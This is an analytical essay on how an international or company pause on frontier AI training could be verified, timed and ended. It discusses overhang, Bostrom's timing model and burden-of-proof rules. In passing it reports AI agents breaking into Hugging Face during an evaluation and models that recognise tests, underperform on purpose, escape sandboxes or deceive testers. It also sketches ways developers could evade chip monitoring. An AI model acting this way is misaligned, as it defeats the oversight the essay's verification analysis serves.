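If the threefold trend continued for ten years, nobody could stop a determined group from matching Astra. Matching Astra may not be what governments fear most, and a run with 100 times its effective compute would still take about 41,000 chips after five years. Progress would probably slow once researchers could not test ideas at full scale. But a long ban that relies on finding chips also depends on the limits on research in MIRI's draft, which are harder to check. Governments would interview researchers and use whistleblowers and intelligence, and inspectors would treat any unapproved method in a permitted training run as a sign of forbidden research.

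Inspectors don't have to make cheating impossible if they can catch it early enough. *AI Breakout Time* borrows an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to lengthen the time the country would need to make a bomb if it broke the deal. Applied to AI, a country that seized 100,000 monitored chips could repeat the Astra run in four to six months, while one that could seize only 10,000 would need more than three years. Other countries would have that long to respond with sanctions or, under MIRI's draft, with stronger measures to disrupt the project. The Iran deal later collapsed, for reasons the post describes as largely unrelated to this mechanism, but the collapse still shows that a government can leave an agreement even when inspections work.

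### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must check that the chips are running existing models and not training new ones. Companies would object to inspectors reading their customers' conversations, so researchers have looked for differences between training and running a model that can be observed from the outside.

Training requires chips to communicate far more than inference does. Groups of chips that train a model together must repeatedly combine their corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, one full exchange comes to about two terabytes. Over a link limited to one gigabit a second, that takes 4.4 hours, so 10,000 exchanges would take five years. A thousand-word answer to a customer crosses the same link almost instantly. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments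 on AI chips in which limits of this kind separated training from inference. Developers could respond by exchanging corrections less often or compressing them. If they managed a hundredfold reduction without harming the training, the five years would shrink to under three weeks.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a demanding standard for such checks. Its author would be confident that governments had substantially slowed training only if they achieved at least one of three things. They could obtain proof that declared work accounted for more than 95% of the chips' computation. They could have inspectors wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, since a training run would lose whatever it had not saved, while a chip serving customers could reload the same approved model and carry on. Or they could have inspectors repeat the chips' calculations and compare the answers,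 so that less than 0.01% of the output could carry hidden data, such as corrections for a training run elsewhere.

When the post appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Engineers have made some progress. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites a first test of memory wipes and describes a design that combines all three ideas. The system would record each calculation a model makes, which chip ran it and when, and could also check that a data centre runs only approved models. But a paper design and a few separate tests are still far from a system that the US and China would each trust inside the other's data centres.

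If states didn't trust the monitoring technology, they would have a crude alternative. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that they could switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Checking that a machine has no power is easy, but states would lose everything they earn from running existing models, which would make a moratorium much less attractive. Good monitoring technology therefore affects whether governments agree to a moratorium as well as whether they keep to it.

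### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed building the limit on training into the chips. Under their "hardwired pause", manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The pause might last about ten years.

Training and inference share many calculations, but training also requires calculating how to change each weight and storing the change. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the paper, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only approved models. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the co-authors, describes a stricter version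 in which the circuits contain the weights of one approved model. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon comes out, a drawback that would largely disappear during a pause.

The approval requirement is important because it would block one way to cheat. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation is inference, used to have the model attempt tasks. A developer could run these attempts on inference-only chips and update the weights on a smaller number of hidden training chips. This would not work if the inference-only chips ran only approved models, because they would not run the updated one.

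The plan relies on a narrow supply chain for chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and those machines depend on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. A few governments could therefore control what kinds of chips the world produces. Fithian says China has come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own, but is still far from succeeding.

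Existing chips are the weak point of the hardwired pause, because manufacturers would need time to produce enough inference-only chips. Until then, governments would have to find the old ones and check that nobody was training on them. Fithian is optimistic about finding them, because a business that spends $10 million on computers will usually report the purchase to get a large tax deduction. Until new chips replaced the old ones, the pause would depend on the same unfinished monitoring tools as MIRI's treaty. Fithian expects these tools to take some time to become reliable, but thinks they don't have to be perfect, because cheating on a scale that advanced the frontier would be very hard to disguise.

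He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. That makes it hard for China to hide a run like Astra's, which would take up a considerable part of its hardware. The US could hide chips more easily among its much larger stock, so China would have good reason to demand strict inspections of American data centres.

Mint accepts the objection that the plan would slow AI, since that is the plan's purpose, but suggests that scientists could still use training chips openly in internationally governed "scientific preserves". It also admits that countries might be tempted to cheat, and that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide. But it argues that the countries would be playing a repeated game, in which a country that cheats may lose more when the agreement breaks down than it gains now.

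Payoffs like those of the two companies in the prisoner's dilemma show how much this reply depends on inspections. Suppose that two countries each get 3 points a year while both pause. A country that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out, after which both race and get 1 a year. If *k* is the number of years before the rival finds out, and *d* is how much a country values next year compared with this year, keeping the agreement is better when

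*d*ᵏ ≥ 1/3

If inspectors find cheating within a year, a country has reason to comply as long as it values next year at least a third as much as this year. If they take five years, it has to value next year at least 80% as much. The paper lists impatient policymakers among the plan's weaknesses, and quick detection is the best remedy. But the calculation assumes that the game continues after the cheating is caught, and a country that thinks one successful training run would give it permanent superiority has no later losses to fear.

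The paper also warns that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists, as Bellamy and Frosst fear. Nvidia would have reason to object too, because the plan would end production of its main product. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the catastrophic scenarios totally unfounded. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan. The paper considers only a future in which the US and China both want to pause if each can be confident that the other is doing so, so it shows at most that they could pause if they wanted to.

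### Checking a pause that depends on tests

Inference-only chips would be of little use for a conditional pause, because a chip can't distinguish a training run with a good safety case from one without. Somebody has to examine the model to do that. Amodei's embedded evaluators would work inside a company, where they could see models before release and watch how staff use them.

They would need a digital fingerprint of the weights and access to the records of what the company's computers run, because the company could show them a weaker model than the one its researchers use. They would need enough time and computation for proper elicitation. They would also need to read the logs from training and internal use, since OpenAI's agents did some of their worst damage there. Such access let METR and Redwood Research find serious weaknesses in their review of OpenAI, but they had not verified the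 repairs.

Access doesn't make the evaluators independent. If the company chooses them, pays them and can end the arrangement, they have a reason to judge it leniently. Homeland Security News Wire notes that Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max. Embedded evaluators would be more likely to notice that kind of concealment, but they still could not stop a training run unless a contract or a law gave them that power. Honest evaluators can also disagree, as METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

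A simpler measurement would leave less to argue about. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He did not say what the first limit should be. An inspector could measure perplexity on a secret set of documents, and unlike a compute cap, the limit would not loosen as algorithms improved. But the limit would miss abilities that a model gains later through reinforcement learning, which can improve its hacking without improving its text prediction. A developer could also train a model to do badly at predicting the kind of documents the inspector uses.

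A temporary halt is easier for a national regulator to enforce than any of this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four options and recommends starting with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference. Evaluators would then only have to check whether any training was happening, not whether a particular run was safe.

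Test results would also be hard to check between countries. To check American results properly, Chinese inspectors would have to work with models as good at hacking as Astra. No US government is likely to allow that, and China is unlikely to give American inspectors the same access to its models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even their checks on chips could leak sensitive information, but an inspector who counts chips learns much less than one who experiments with the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an initial sketch of how countries could check that all frontier development follows a safety case, but warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI. A model that helped its developer cheat could attack the monitoring devices under either a ban or a conditional pause, and under a conditional pause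 it could also mislead the testers about itself.

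## The costs of stopping too early or too late

Even if governments could verify compliance with a pause, they would have to decide when to begin it. Supporters of waiting think a month of pause is worth much more when dangerous models are close, but supporters of a moratorium think it may be too late to start one by then.

### Learning from stronger models

One argument for delaying a pause is that safety researchers learn most from the strongest models. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so people have to try something, see how it fails and correct it. In her view, a pause in 2023 would have broken this feedback loop, because researchers would have had only GPT-4 and weaker models, which developers could already control fairly well. She cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when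 researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and worked mostly on theory. She thinks that work did little good and spread some misleading ideas.

That history is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers before 2020 had no capable language models to study, but researchers during a pause would still have the existing ones. Early theory may also have failed because the problem is very hard, in which case experiments may fail too. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* in 2023 that people could already learn a huge amount by studying the models of the day.

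Later research partly supports both sides. OpenAI and Apollo Research watched evaluation awareness grow during the training of o3, a model that a lasting moratorium from March 2023 would have prevented. Belrose was right that stronger models would reveal new problems. But researchers now have models that recognise tests, do badly on purpose when told to, and break out of their sandboxes. To study such problems, researchers seem to lack time more than they lack strong models, as Apollo did with Astra. This weakens the case for waiting longer to pause.

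PauseAI would let an agency approve some larger training runs so that researchers could learn from them. This would help only if someone could show beforehand that a run was safe. If nobody can, PauseAI suggests trying to augment human intelligence with other technologies, a much more speculative plan.

### Whether people become more willing to stop

Some supporters of a conditional pause expect a later pause to last longer, because more people will accept a stop and its costs as evidence of danger becomes clearer. An early pause may use up people's patience. Karnofsky worried that people would think its advocates had "cried wolf" and would then resume development faster than before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that a call for a pause can do this damage even if nobody obeys it, because the people who made it lose credibility when no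 catastrophe follows.

The 2023 letter is a small test of that last fear. Developers ignored it and no catastrophe followed, but many of their employees still supported the 2026 letter on pacing, soon after the Hugging Face break-in. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post by someone who had advocated pausing, says that researchers sounded optimistic a few months earlier and that a pause or slowdown now seems pretty likely.

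However, stopping may become harder as the evidence for it grows. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when its leaders saw that they might soon have to keep it. The break-in was serious enough to frighten people but mild enough for them to repair the damage, and nobody can count on the next warning being like that.

### Spending a lead

A pause that binds only some developers lets the others catch up. This matters most if the leaders are more careful than their rivals, as many supporters of waiting assume. PauseAI partly agrees. It considers it lucky that the leaders are OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which were founded by people worried about AI risk. A pause of fixed length could therefore leave a larger number of less careful companies at the frontier. PauseAI answers that the pause it proposes would bind everyone and last until people can build AI safely.

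Belrose doubted that a pause would ever bind everyone. If only some countries paused, she expected their least cautious researchers to work for laboratories abroad, perhaps remotely. She also expected illegal laboratories to rent foreign chips over the internet and other governments to invest heavily to get ahead. PauseAI replies that the US, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply of AI chips tightly enough to keep them from uncooperative states. This argument is more persuasive for new chips than for those already abroad.

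A developer can also deliberately use up its lead by pausing. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate on pausing, explains that a leading lab could do this without government involvement or an agreement with its rivals. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a developer that used up six months of its lead in 2023 would have to rebuild that lead before it could pause alone again.

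The length of such a pause depends on how fast rivals keep moving. They may slow down when the leader stops, because they often learn from it. If they continue at a fraction *f* of their former speed, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/*f* months. Amodei usually expects an American lead over China of at most six to twelve months. That lead would allow a pause of eight to sixteen months if Chinese developers kept three-quarters of their speed, or one to two years if they kept half.

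Given these numbers, the lead is worth saving only if it lasts until it is needed. Rivals can shrink the lead by copying published methods, distilling the leader's models or stealing its weights. It is also unclear how much more careful the leaders are than their rivals, since both OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of agents in 2026.

### The overhang

An overhang builds up if chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody may use them to train stronger models. Suppose the computation available for a training run grows fivefold a year during the stop. A developer could then use 2.2 times as much as before once a six-month pause ended, and 25 times as much after two years. In general, if the inputs to training grow by a factor *g* a year, a pause of *t* years allows a jump of

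*J* = *g*ᵗ

The table shows how much depends on what else stops.

| What continues during the pause | Jump after 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation grows 5-fold a year | 2.2 | 25 | 3,125 |
| The same, and algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 3.9 | 225 | about 760,000 |
| Chips get cheaper at Belrose's rate, with spending flat | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Chip production stops, but algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 1.7 | 9 | 243 |
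| Chip production and algorithmic research both stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At Belrose's rate, computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. This gives a much smaller jump than the fivefold rate because it leaves out growth in spending. Estimates of hardware progress alone also vary widely. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagined three new generations of chips in a three-year pause, each four times better than the one before. The same money would then buy 64 times as much computing power, compared with 2.3 times at Belrose's rate.

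The overhang is a weak objection to a six-month pause but a serious one to a five-year pause that covers only training. Even if algorithms kept improving during a six-month pause, the resulting 3.9-fold jump in effective compute would be slightly smaller than the fourfold increase that Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed between tests.

But a large overhang does not necessarily make a pause harmful. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates the claim that a pause does net harm from the claim that it helps less than it first appears to. If developers catch up immediately after a two-year pause, they are roughly where they would have been without it, and the world has had two more years to prepare. To argue that the pause does net harm, one must also claim that a sudden 25-fold jump is much more dangerous than the same growth spread over two years.

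Belrose argues that gradual progress lets people use well-tested AI systems to help control slightly stronger ones, and gives them time to notice mistakes. She thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps. Someone who expects even gradual progress to end badly will care much less about avoiding such jumps. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls racing to avoid an overhang suicidal, because people are too far from knowing how to align the resulting systems.

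Governments could lift a pause gradually, but Belrose points out that progress would still be faster than normal during the transition. Suppose the supply of chips grows fivefold a year, so that after a two-year pause developers could train with 25 times the permitted computation. If governments then let training computation grow 25-fold a year, the gap would take two years to close. Allowing only fivefold growth would avoid the faster progress, but developers would always have enough chips to use 25 times the permitted computation.

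PauseAI's proposed limits on AI chips would make the jump smaller. If manufacturers stopped making these chips, the part of the jump that comes from hardware would mostly disappear, although a developer could still move chips from serving customers to training. The remaining jump would depend on algorithms, which are harder to control.

### The search for precedents

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies, which together gave several hundred graphs. A good precedent would show steady progress, then a stop caused by an outside event such as a war or a ban, and then a rapid return to the old trend because inputs had improved.

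AI Impacts found no good example of a technology that paused and then quickly caught up with its old trend. The closest was the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947 because of the Second World War. Progress did not properly resume until 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines developed for military aircraft. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend, and progress soon stopped again. Few people spent much money on the record, so in a more important field somebody might have tried a new technology like the jet engine sooner.

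Optical cables and particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by rapid gains, but technical problems within those fields caused the delays. Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, looked like a more promising case because factories kept improving while it lasted. AI Impacts could not find data on production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost. The growth of the US navy between the world wars came up as another possible case in a forum discussion of the search, but it did not change the conclusion because naval spending depends mostly on the international situation.

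AI Impacts suggests several reasons for the lack of precedents. Governments rarely lift a temporary ban completely. A ban also drives investors and talented people into other fields and reduces demand for the technology's inputs, which then improve more slowly. Companies that could not train new AI models might buy fewer chips, but they would still need chips to run existing models, so demand would fall much less under a ban on training than under a ban on AI.

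A reader commenting on AI Impacts' article raises a more basic problem with the comparison. Progress in most technologies depends on new ideas in their own field, which a ban prevents people from finding. But progress in AI may depend mainly on computation, which gets cheaper during a pause. AI Impacts considers an overhang plausible but does not think people should expect one by default. That seems fair for a ban that ends slowly and partially, but an overhang seems more likely after a short pause with a fixed end date, which would keep investors and researchers in place.

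### The benefits people would have to wait for

Bostrom's 2026 paper is the most detailed attempt to calculate the best length of delay. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He asks which launch date gives the people alive today the most years of life.

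He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would give more expected years of life unless its chance of killing everyone exceeded 97%.

Waiting changes the calculation, because safety work can lower the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *g* the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. In Bostrom's formula, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to

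*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

At that point, waiting another day loses as many expected years of life as it saves. The table combines this level with some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
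| 0% | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom then treats the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) separately from a pause between developing AGI and deploying it widely. AGI is, broadly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have AGI, because they can study the system itself and use it to help them. In one set of assumptions, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. A pause of 1.3 years would then remove 48% of the risk. At the 5% a year he assumes before AGI in some scenarios, the same reduction would take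 12.6 years.

This quantifies the argument about learning from stronger models. Bostrom also finds that if the timing of AGI's arrival can be chosen, speeding up its development often gives the best result. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises the paper as saying that a pause might make sense "at the very end of the exponential" but is risky.

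Bostrom assumed these rates, and other inputs matter just as much. If safety work removed 10% of the risk a year and superintelligence extended life to only 60 years instead of 1,400, it would be best to launch once the risk had fallen to 6.4% instead of 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, this would lengthen the best wait from eight months to 10.8 years. Bostrom agrees that anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would also justify a longer wait, but he does not estimate how likely they are.

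He also counts only the interests of people alive today. A risk of extinction weighs much more heavily if future generations count, and he cites his earlier work showing that even very long delays could then be worthwhile. In an online discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that leaving out future generations is correct. Some people alive today would also choose differently. For example, a commenter on *We're Not Ready* was willing to die without longevity treatments from AI if his children survived.

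The most doubtful assumption for a training pause is that the main danger comes at launch. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any launch. If an AGI can do serious harm while its makers study it, the best time to stop may be before they train it. Bostrom considers a version of his calculation in which the world becomes more dangerous once AGI exists. The best pause is shorter in that version, because only launching ends the danger there.

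Bostrom's treatment of tests has a similar limitation, because the systems he imagines can't recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. They take repeated tests, and each fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails one test in five. Letting the results decide the launch date gives a better outcome in all eight of his scenarios, though the gain is never more than 3.6%. This still supports the general idea of a conditional pause.

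### Acting before there is a warning

Supporters of an early stop, such as David Manheim in the 2023 debate, point out that laws and treaties take years. Manheim wanted governments to start work at once on monitoring computation and on a treaty, with a pause about two years later. He did not ask for an immediate halt, because nobody could yet monitor one. He also suggested that an agency like the US drug regulator approve small systems quickly and watch new frontier models closely. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed that "we absolutely cannot delay responding" and that a pause on large training runs was needed.

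Manheim noted that even a law passed immediately might not take effect for months or years, and that companies could then challenge it in court. Climate treaties take a decade or more to convene. Nuclear arms treaties between two countries take years to begin and another three or four to negotiate. If a treaty takes four years and clear evidence of danger comes one year before the danger itself, negotiators have to begin three years before the evidence arrives.

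On Manheim's timetable, a pause would have begun in 2025. As of December 2026, the US still has not made China a serious offer. Manheim was right that governments move slowly, but the delay also shows that an early appeal does not necessarily start negotiations.

Treaties are slow to negotiate, which is a reason to start negotiating early. It is a reason to stop training early only if developers would otherwise reach a dangerous level before the negotiators finish. Manheim was open to a conditional pause, and he thought the remaining warning signs might appear within two years, so a conditional pause could have started before the one he proposed. He disagreed with supporters of waiting mainly about whether governments could prepare in time.

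The case for stopping sooner is stronger if nobody can recognise the last safe moment. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that a modest increase in scale, or better ways of using an existing model, might lead to catastrophic risk. He added that if somebody stole a model's weights and spread them, people could make the model more dangerous later, and nobody could recall them. A model that is safe when its training ends may therefore be unsafe a year later.

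Supporters of a conditional pause reply that developers can stop well before models become dangerous. One 2023 proposal was to pause as soon as a model could complete ten of ARC Evals' autonomous replication tasks. But an early trigger looks excessive when a model reaches it. In 2024, Anthropic dropped its own limit based on such tasks, perhaps rightly. Yet if companies remove each early trigger for this reason, they will stop only at a late one.

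PauseAI is stricter and cites Stuart Russell's advice to act as though an uncertain deadline will be the earliest possible one. Taken literally, this advice would justify stopping no matter how small the chance of imminent danger, so it can't settle the question by itself. PauseAI also says that people have to weigh the risks against the downsides of pausing. Its more practical argument is that stopping early leaves room for mistakes. If enforcement is imperfect or somebody invents a better algorithm, the resulting models may still be too weak to be dangerous.

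Faster research would leave less time for any of this. In 2023, some supporters of a conditional pause expected progress to slow before the pause began, which would have reduced both the overhang and the loss of lead. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were a year earlier.

Suppose a warning comes when the danger is two years away at today's speed. If the speed doubles every year, the time left is *T* years, where

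(2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2 = 2

This gives about 15 months. A danger that is four years away at today's speed would arrive in 23 months. One doubling at one company is poor evidence that the speed will keep doubling, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. But a treaty that takes four years would come too late in both cases.

AI can also speed up safety research, which is one reason Bostrom expects so much progress just after AGI exists. How much it would help depends on whether researchers can trust the results. If a system hides its mistakes or recognises when it is being tested, it could produce a lot of safety research that doesn't reduce the danger to people.

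### Which beliefs favour which date

Bostrom's rates can also show how the main disagreements affect when to pause. Suppose developers can pause for only one year in total. At these rates, a year's pause just after AGI arrives removes 43% of the risk, and a six-month pause removes 34%. But if developers wait, the pause may never happen, because the warning comes too late or nobody agrees to stop. If *c* is the share of the risk that a year of research on current models would remove, waiting is better when the chance that the later pause happens is greater than *c* divided by 43%, or by 34% for the six-month pause.

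| Risk removed by a year's pause now | Chance needed for a later one-year pause | For a later six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 15% |
| 10% | 23% | 29% |
| 25% | 58% | 73% |
| 40% | 93% | waiting is never better |

Someone who thinks current models teach researchers little should therefore wait, even if they doubt a later pause will happen. Someone who thinks a year with Astra would remove a quarter of the risk should wait only if a later pause is more likely than not. The calculation leaves out harm from training the stronger model in the meantime, so it is somewhat biased towards waiting.

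Faster progress near the threshold makes a later pause less likely to start in time, but it could also make that pause more productive if AI does useful safety research. People who expect steady progress and clear warnings have good reason to wait, while those who expect danger within a few months of its first sign should want to stop sooner.

A developer's lead limits how long it can pause alone. A company three months ahead may reasonably save its lead for later, but even then it can't count on a long pause. A company or country two years ahead could stop now for a year and still be a year ahead. Under a global agreement that every rival kept, nobody would lose a lead by stopping early, so the main drawbacks would be delayed benefits, any overhang and strain on the public's patience.

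## How a pause ends

The drawbacks of a pause grow with time, so its supporters also have to explain how it would end. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months. PauseAI would wait until people can build AI safely and control it democratically. Anthropic plans to resume pretraining in January if it is satisfied by then. These proposals leave the decision to resume to different people, and each proposal could let training restart too soon or keep it stopped permanently.

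### Who decides

| Condition for resuming | Who decides | On what evidence | How it could end too soon | How it could last forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer thinks its safeguards are sufficient | The developer's executives | Internal tests and repairs | Competition makes weak evidence look good enough | Unlikely while rivals keep training |
| An outside body approves | A regulator or treaty body | Tests and arguments, many of them from the developer | The body lacks access or gives in to pressure | Officials fear blame for a disaster more than blame for a delay |
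| A fixed term runs out | Whoever sets the date | None on the day itself | The date comes before the safety work is done | Governments keep renewing the term |
| Scientists broadly agree and the public supports it | Nobody in particular | Expert opinion and polls | Opinion changes faster than the evidence | A large minority of experts stays unconvinced |

Anthropic's present delay depends on both a fixed term and the developer's judgement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. The number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain, so Anthropic's executives will have to judge when they have done enough.

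OpenAI's release of Astra shows how such a judgement can go wrong. Rodriguez (2026) complains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI released Astra even though testers had told it they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. This is a little harsh, because OpenAI had other evidence and had delayed the release over Astra's hacking ability, then built safeguards against it. But a developer can deal with the danger that prompted a pause, then resume while testers are still unsure about a different one.

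Supporters of the 2023 letter argued that a company deciding for itself when to resume faces the same competitive pressure that made it scale up, so they wanted it to have to convince outsiders. Amodei's proposed law would partly do this, since an agency could greatly extend the 60-to-90-day wait before a developer may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. OpenAI's plan would first require proof that people can see and understand what a model is doing. But UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki has also acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, so an outside body would probably have to measure it itself.

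A pause with a fixed length avoids arguments about whether the evidence justifies ending it. For example, for the first 14 days after training a model, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to increase capabilities, though safety and security work can continue. An inspector with access to the company's records could easily check this. However, a fixed pause may end before researchers have learned enough.

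The October 2025 statement against superintelligence asks for scientific consensus and public support, but names nobody to decide when either exists. Experts could agree about the risk and still disagree about resuming. In Bostrom's calculations, the acceptable risk ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on how fast safety work was reducing it. Nobody knows how long a consensus would take to form. *We're Not Ready* warned that even decades of effort might not produce sufficient protections.

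A pause can also end for reasons unrelated to safety. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading developer stop work on capabilities, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. Irving thinks this might be no harder to get than a promise to pause if others do, since such promises require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. His plan also needs some of that evidence, because the company must judge whether its rivals are really following. The plan limits what the company can lose, but if nobody follows, training resumes during a race, however dangerous the next model may be.

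### The same test at the end

An unconditional moratorium may end on a set date or because rivals refuse to join. Otherwise, it needs a test of safety before training can resume, and somebody must decide whether a model might be hiding an ability or behaving well only because it recognises the test. The moratorium therefore postpones problems that a conditional pause faces from the start.

Paul Christiano now wants to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano also doubts that current methods of assessing risk would reveal problems in time. That is a good reason to stop, but those methods would have to improve before anyone could rely on them to decide that alignment was ready.

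Supporters of a moratorium can reply that the burden of proof is different. Under the usual kind of conditional pause, training continues unless somebody shows danger, whereas under a moratorium it stays stopped until somebody shows safety. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 planned models are dangerous, and that the evidence divides them like this:

| What the evidence shows | Dangerous models | Safe models |
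|---|---|---|
| Clear danger | 40 | 20 |
| Nothing clear | 55 | 580 |
| Clear safety | 5 | 300 |

If only clear evidence of danger stops training, 940 models go ahead, and 60 of them (6.4%) are dangerous. If training requires clear evidence of safety, 305 go ahead, and five of them (1.6%) are dangerous. The second rule also blocks 600 of the 900 safe models, while the first blocks 20.

The stricter rule's advantage shrinks if models can deceive the testers. Suppose 20 of the dangerous models with unclear results learn to look clearly safe. The stricter rule lets 325 models through, of which 25 (7.7%) are dangerous. It still stops more dangerous models than the other rule, but the models it approves are no longer safer on average than those the other rule approves. A strict burden of proof therefore helps much more when testers are uncertain about a dangerous model than when the model looks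 safe to them.

A conditional pause can use the strict rule too, as Anthropic's did in 2024. A moratorium adds time without pressure from rivals. If everyone kept to it, no company would fall behind by testing for six more months. Investors and patients waiting for new medicines would still want it to end, but their pressure is probably easier to resist than the pressure of a competitor's next release.

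Testing at the end of a moratorium is harder in one respect, however, because the next model exists only as a plan and testers have to predict its behaviour from smaller ones. Under a conditional pause, they usually have the model itself to test. Raising the limit gradually could reduce the uncertainty. Going from MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷, roughly the size of the Astra run if its chips matched H100s, would take five fourfold steps, or two and a half years with six months of testing after each. The moratorium would then end as a series of conditional pauses, since each further increase would depend on the latest test results.

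### Could a pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that campaigning for a generic AI pause could produce an indefinite one. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would legally hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Governments might intend this from the start, or they might regulate so strictly that nobody could build anything, which he thought had more or less happened to American nuclear power. They might also keep extending a temporary pause. His example was Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power for three months following the 2011 Fukushima accident and then abandoned it altogether.

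Germany is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Angela Merkel's government did not extend the reactors' lives until 2010, and the three-month suspension led back to the older policy, which many Germans still supported.

More generally, Barnett expected an extension because no available method can prove that an AI system is safe if the main fear is that it will hide its intentions. He doubted that researchers could provide such proof in six months, and thought it might take decades or even centuries. He also expected governments to hesitate because an overhang would make resuming look dangerous. Tests too weak to trigger a conditional pause could therefore also be too weak to justify ending a moratorium.

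Barnett also thought a long pause would become increasingly oppressive to enforce. Countries fail to eliminate tax havens, and a country that broke an AI pause might gain far more than a tax haven does. If an international ban made computing hardware 11 times as expensive, and the price of computation kept halving every two to three years, as it has historically, the increase would disappear in seven to ten years. If better algorithms also halved the computation needed every nine months, an estimate Barnett cites for computer vision, the two trends together would offset the increase in about two years. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, whose habits could survive long after the pause.

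Barnett accepted that a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state. In 2023 he thought the arguments for such a catastrophe were too abstract, and noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on most of human morality. The break-ins of 2026 make the evidence much less abstract, though they don't prove that a catastrophe is close.

One critic replied that governments would almost certainly rather resume training than accept totalitarian surveillance, so calling for a pause makes such surveillance only slightly more likely. If so, the difficulty of enforcing a pause is also a reason to expect it to end. Barnett answered that totalitarian government is not rare, since about 26% of the world's people live in closed autocracies. That figure is evidence against the claim that totalitarianism is extremely unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that a pause would cause it.

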